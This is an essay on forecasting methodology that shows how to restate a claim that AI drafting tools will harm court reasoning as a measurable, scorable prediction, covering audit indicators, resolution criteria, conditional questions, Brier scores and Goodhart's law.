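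Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe asking experts for warning signs that are closely related to the outcome of interest but not to one another. Two error counts from the same files would mostly repeat each other. One indicator could therefore come from the judgments and the other from the judges:

| Indicator | Yearly measurement in each court | Expected without the tools | Threshold |
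|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reasons | Two outside lawyers read 100 randomly chosen judgments and count those that don't answer the losing party's main argument | 5% | 10 points higher |
| Missed errors | Judges check 50 mock drafts, each containing one false statement of law | 20% missed | 20 points higher |

The audit would cover 40,000 judgments a year. If each lawyer who reads a judgment spends half an hour on it, the audit would need about 25 full-time lawyers, which a justice ministry could afford.

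Thresholds should be far enough from normal results that courts rarely cross them by chance. If a court's true rate of missing reasons is 5 per cent, an audit of 100 judgments will find 15 or more only about once in 7,000 audits. But the audit will miss many borderline courts. A court whose true rate is 15 per cent would reach a threshold of 15 in just over half of all years, and would reach it two years running only about three times in ten.

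### Reach, horizon and baseline

To provide a baseline, the ministry chooses 40 of the 400 courts by lottery and keeps drafting tools out of them. The other 360 may use the tools. The author must then decide how many of the 360 would have to get worse for the problem to be one of law in general rather than of some bad courts. A quarter, or 90 courts, is defensible, though another author could reasonably choose half. The claim also needs a date and a minimum duration, so the courts must cross both thresholds in 2030 and again in 2031.

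This comparison misses any harm that reaches all 400 courts at once, such as a flood of AI-written filings, so an author who worries about that needs a second claim.

### A probability and what it rests on

No country has used these tools long enough to provide a base rate, so the author has to estimate the probability in steps. Suppose the author estimates a 60 to 80 per cent chance that most courts will adopt the tools by 2029 and, if they do, a 10 to 30 per cent chance that a quarter of the courts will cross both thresholds. If most courts don't adopt them, the chance of this is close to zero.

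- Low end: 60% × 10% = 6%
- High end: 80% × 30% = 24%

That rounds to 5 to 25 per cent, but most of the intelligence analysts in Wark's survey would have taken "likely" to mean 60 to 80 per cent. The rewritten harm is also much milder than the destruction of the rule of law, so it ought to be more probable. An author who gets this far learns before publication either that they never believed the original sentence or that their estimate for one of the steps is too low.

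The full claim might then read:

> There is a 5 to 25 per cent chance that, in both 2030 and 2031, at least 90 of the 360 trial courts allowed to use AI drafting tools will do much worse than the average of the 40 courts without them. A court does much worse if its judgments leave the losing party's main argument unanswered at least 10 percentage points more often and its judges miss at least 20 percentage points more of the false statements of law in mock drafts. This would probably happen because judges start from AI drafts, check them less as caseloads grow, and lose practice at reasoning for themselves. A new rule could restore proper written reasons within a year, but the judges' skills might take five years or more to recover. The range is based on judgement, not past cases, so confidence in it is low. If, in 2029, courts that have used the tools for most judgments since 2026 do no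 worse on either measure than the courts without them, the estimate should fall below 5 per cent.

The last sentence describes an observation that could be made two years before the final result and would count against the claim. Without that sentence, an author could explain away every good audit by saying the damage was still to come.

Few readers want all of this in an opening paragraph. A headline could give a 5 to 25 per cent chance that AI drafting tools will badly weaken the reasoning of a quarter of trial courts by 2031, and the details could go in a note. But the headline has to match the note. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on whether the American government would forgive debt. The government did so, but not by law or executive order, which were the only methods the market's rules counted. Many traders who had correctly predicted forgiveness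 lost their money.

### Writing the resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. Metaculus advises writers to define their terms, name a reliable source of data, think through borderline cases, and say what happens if the source stops publishing. For the trial courts, the criteria might include these:

- The main argument is the one that takes up most space in the losing party's final submission. If the two lawyers disagree about whether the judgment answers it, a third decides.
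- The source is the ministry's audit report, due by June 2032. If the ministry cancels the audit, a named university audits archived judgments and runs the mock drafts itself. If it can't, the claim is void, not false.
- If courts merge, the threshold stays at a quarter of those allowed to use the tools.
- If judges in a court without the tools secretly use a chatbot, the court stays in the comparison group. Removing it would spoil the lottery, because courts that cheat may differ from the rest.

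Nobody can foresee every odd case. *Systematizing Epistemics* contrasts writing all the details in advance with stating general principles and a procedure for settling details later. For a harm that is five years away, it seems best to do some of both. Whoever makes the claim can write the rules, add a sentence on their purpose, and name an arbiter with no stake in the result, so that two strangers need to agree only on who decides the hard cases.

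### Conditional questions

Most countries won't assign AI tools at random, but forecasters can instead answer two conditional questions: how likely are the courts to decline if AI use is wide, and how likely if it is restricted? If they answer 20 and 8 per cent, the difference of 12 percentage points may not be the amount that wide use adds to the risk.

But the answers could be 20 and 8 per cent even if AI had no effect at all. Suppose there is an even chance that the government cuts the courts' budgets. Cuts make judges' reasoning worse, and they also make courts more likely to buy AI tools to save money:

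| | Chance that AI use is wide | Chance that courts decline, whatever their use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets cut | 80% | 24% |
| Budgets safe | 20% | 4% |

If AI use turns out to be wide, there is an 80 per cent chance that the government cut the budgets. If use is restricted, the chance is only 20 per cent. So the two forecasts are:

- Wide use: 80% × 24% + 20% × 4% = 20%
- Restricted use: 20% × 24% + 80% × 4% = 8%

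Both forecasts are correct, but a ministry that restricted AI because of them would achieve nothing. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives a medical parallel. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, but they are also richer, thinner and more likely to exercise, so taking the vitamin may reduce the risk of death much less than the comparison suggests. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight makes the same objection to using betting markets to choose policies.

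The opposite bias is also possible. If ministries restrict AI only after a scandal, restrictions will be more common in bad courts and will look harmful.

One remedy is to ask about budgets too. Forecasters would then answer four questions, giving 24 per cent if budgets are cut and 4 per cent if they aren't, at both levels of AI use, which correctly shows that AI use has no effect. This works only for causes that somebody has thought of. Karger and colleagues propose asking what would happen if a government adopted a policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. They point out that an effective carbon tax could look useless in an ordinary conditional forecast if governments would adopt one only after Florida was under water. If the courts question were asked their way, forecasters who understood it would answer 14 per cent with or without the restriction.

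Nobody can check those answers, because the imagined policy never happens. Karger and colleagues propose scoring teams of good forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers, but acknowledge that the forecasters might agree because they share a mistake. Ordinary conditional questions have a milder version of this problem. If AI use turns out to be widespread, nobody will learn whether the forecast for restricted use was accurate.

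### Scoring two writers

Suppose one writer gives the rewritten claim a probability of 20 per cent and another gives it 70 per cent. In 2032 an editor can compare their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who saw a 40 per cent chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria by the end of 2016. Assad stayed in power, so the score was 0.4² = 0.16.

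| | The harm happens | It doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Writer who said 20% | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Writer who said 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

The second writer gets the better score if the harm happens and the first if it doesn't, but neither result proves much. If the true probability was 20 per cent, the harm will still happen one time in five, and when it does, the writer who was wrong about the risk will get the better score. A reader who first trusted both writers equally should be about 78 per cent confident in the second if the harm happens, and about 73 per cent confident in the first if it doesn't.

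Using more questions makes it much easier to tell which writer is the better forecaster. Suppose the writers give the same two probabilities for 20 separate harms, and five of them happen. The first writer's average score is 0.19 and the second's is 0.39. If the true probability of each harm is 20 per cent and the harms are independent, the second writer has only about a 1 in 400 chance of getting the better score. Most pairs of forecasters differ less than these two, and *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell forecasters apart reliably.

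But the outcomes of questions about one country's courts won't be independent. If every pair of the 20 outcomes has a correlation of 0.3, together they contain about as much information as three independent ones. The editor would do better to include questions about other countries, other kinds of court and earlier dates.

Questions with earlier dates can also serve as signposts, which indicate early on which of several possible futures is coming. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes a proposal by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic to use clusters of short-term questions in this way. A useful signpost would change people's minds and has a fair chance of appearing. Suppose an author puts the chance of the rewritten harm at 15 per cent, and sees a 25 per cent chance that judges nationwide will miss 10 percentage points more of the planted errors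 by 2028. If that decline would raise the estimate for the harm to 40 per cent, its absence should lower the estimate to about 7 per cent. Whether the next AI model passes a bar exam might barely change the estimate either way.

McCaslin and colleagues tested questions chosen in this way. Among questions with answers due by 2030, their interview-based ones were on average nine times as informative about extinction risk as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Only eight forecasters provided the ratings, so this ratio is very uncertain.

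### What the numbers leave out

Hartzog and Silbey quote Kay and King's remark that "justice is administered not on averages but in individual cases". The audit, however, measures an average. It gives a wrongly reasoned parking fine the same weight as a wrongly reasoned ten-year sentence, and a court passes easily if it explains its decisions to 90 of every 100 losing parties, even though the other ten get no explanation. The ministry could audit prison sentences separately, but the result would still be an average.

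The measures also leave out legitimacy, which the unexplained tax bill would lack even if the sum were correct. If software wrote a fluent answer to the losing party's main argument in every judgment, and judges signed without reading it, the first indicator would show no damage. The second might not either, if judges could still find errors when tested but no longer looked for them in real cases.

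The author can deal with this by stating the meaning beside the numbers in a sentence or two: "The harm is that people have to obey decisions that no responsible person has considered and explained. The two measures are signs of this harm, and it could occur without them." Describing a case, such as the tax bill, shows readers what the percentages are about and gives the arbiter guidance when the rules produce an absurd result. But the author shouldn't fall back on the broader meaning if the narrower forecast fails. If the courts stay below the thresholds, the forecast was wrong about them, even if the worry behind it remains reasonable.

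### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator can also stop working because people try to improve their scores on it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Once courts know that auditors look for an answer to the losing party's main argument, a supplier can set its tool to add a paragraph that begins "The defendant's main argument was". The rate of missing reasons might then fall from 15 per cent to 2 per cent even though no judge has thought harder about a case. If the ministry used the audit to award contracts, the supplier would have a strong incentive to do this.

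Under a related rule, Metaculus generally rejects questions that would give someone a motive to do harm in order to change the answer. A claim about courts can't avoid this problem entirely, because judges and suppliers will read it.

It helps to choose indicators that people can improve only by doing the job well, and to change the test material every year. Judges who prepare for the mock drafts by practising how to find false statements of law get better at a skill that matters, but adding a standard paragraph doesn't improve their work.

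The ministry could also keep one measure out of any ranking or contract and use it as a check. For example, researchers could ask a sample of losing parties why they lost and compare their answers with the judgments. If the share of judgments with missing reasons fell to 2 per cent but the share of losing parties who could explain why they lost stayed at 50 per cent, the ministry should suspect that the tool was producing reasons that satisfied auditors without helping the parties understand the decision.

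### A version without a probability

Some authors will decline to give a probability, because they think that nobody can estimate one or that a figure would distract from the argument. They can still state the direction, size and reach of the harm they expect:

> If judges use AI drafting tools in 200,000 of the million cases they decide each year and nothing counteracts the tools' effect, more judgments will leave the losing party's main argument unanswered. Within five years, the share that do so will be 5 to 15 percentage points higher in those cases than in similar cases decided without the tools. That is 10,000 to 30,000 more unanswered arguments a year, across as many as 300 of the 400 courts. Training and stricter court rules could prevent some or all of this, but nobody can yet say how likely they are to succeed.

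A ministry can test this version, though an editor can't give it a Brier score. The ministry would provide the tools to some courts, without extra training or rules, and compare them with courts that don't have the tools. If the courts with the tools leave no more arguments unanswered, the author was wrong about the direction. If the difference is one percentage point, the author was right about the direction but exaggerated the size.

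An author could use the condition "if nothing counteracts this" to excuse any failed prediction, so they should list in advance what would count, such as a rule that judges must write the answer to the main argument themselves. At ten minutes a case, that rule would take about 33,000 hours of judges' time a year. A ministry can weigh those hours against 10,000 to 30,000 unanswered arguments, using its own estimate of how likely they are.
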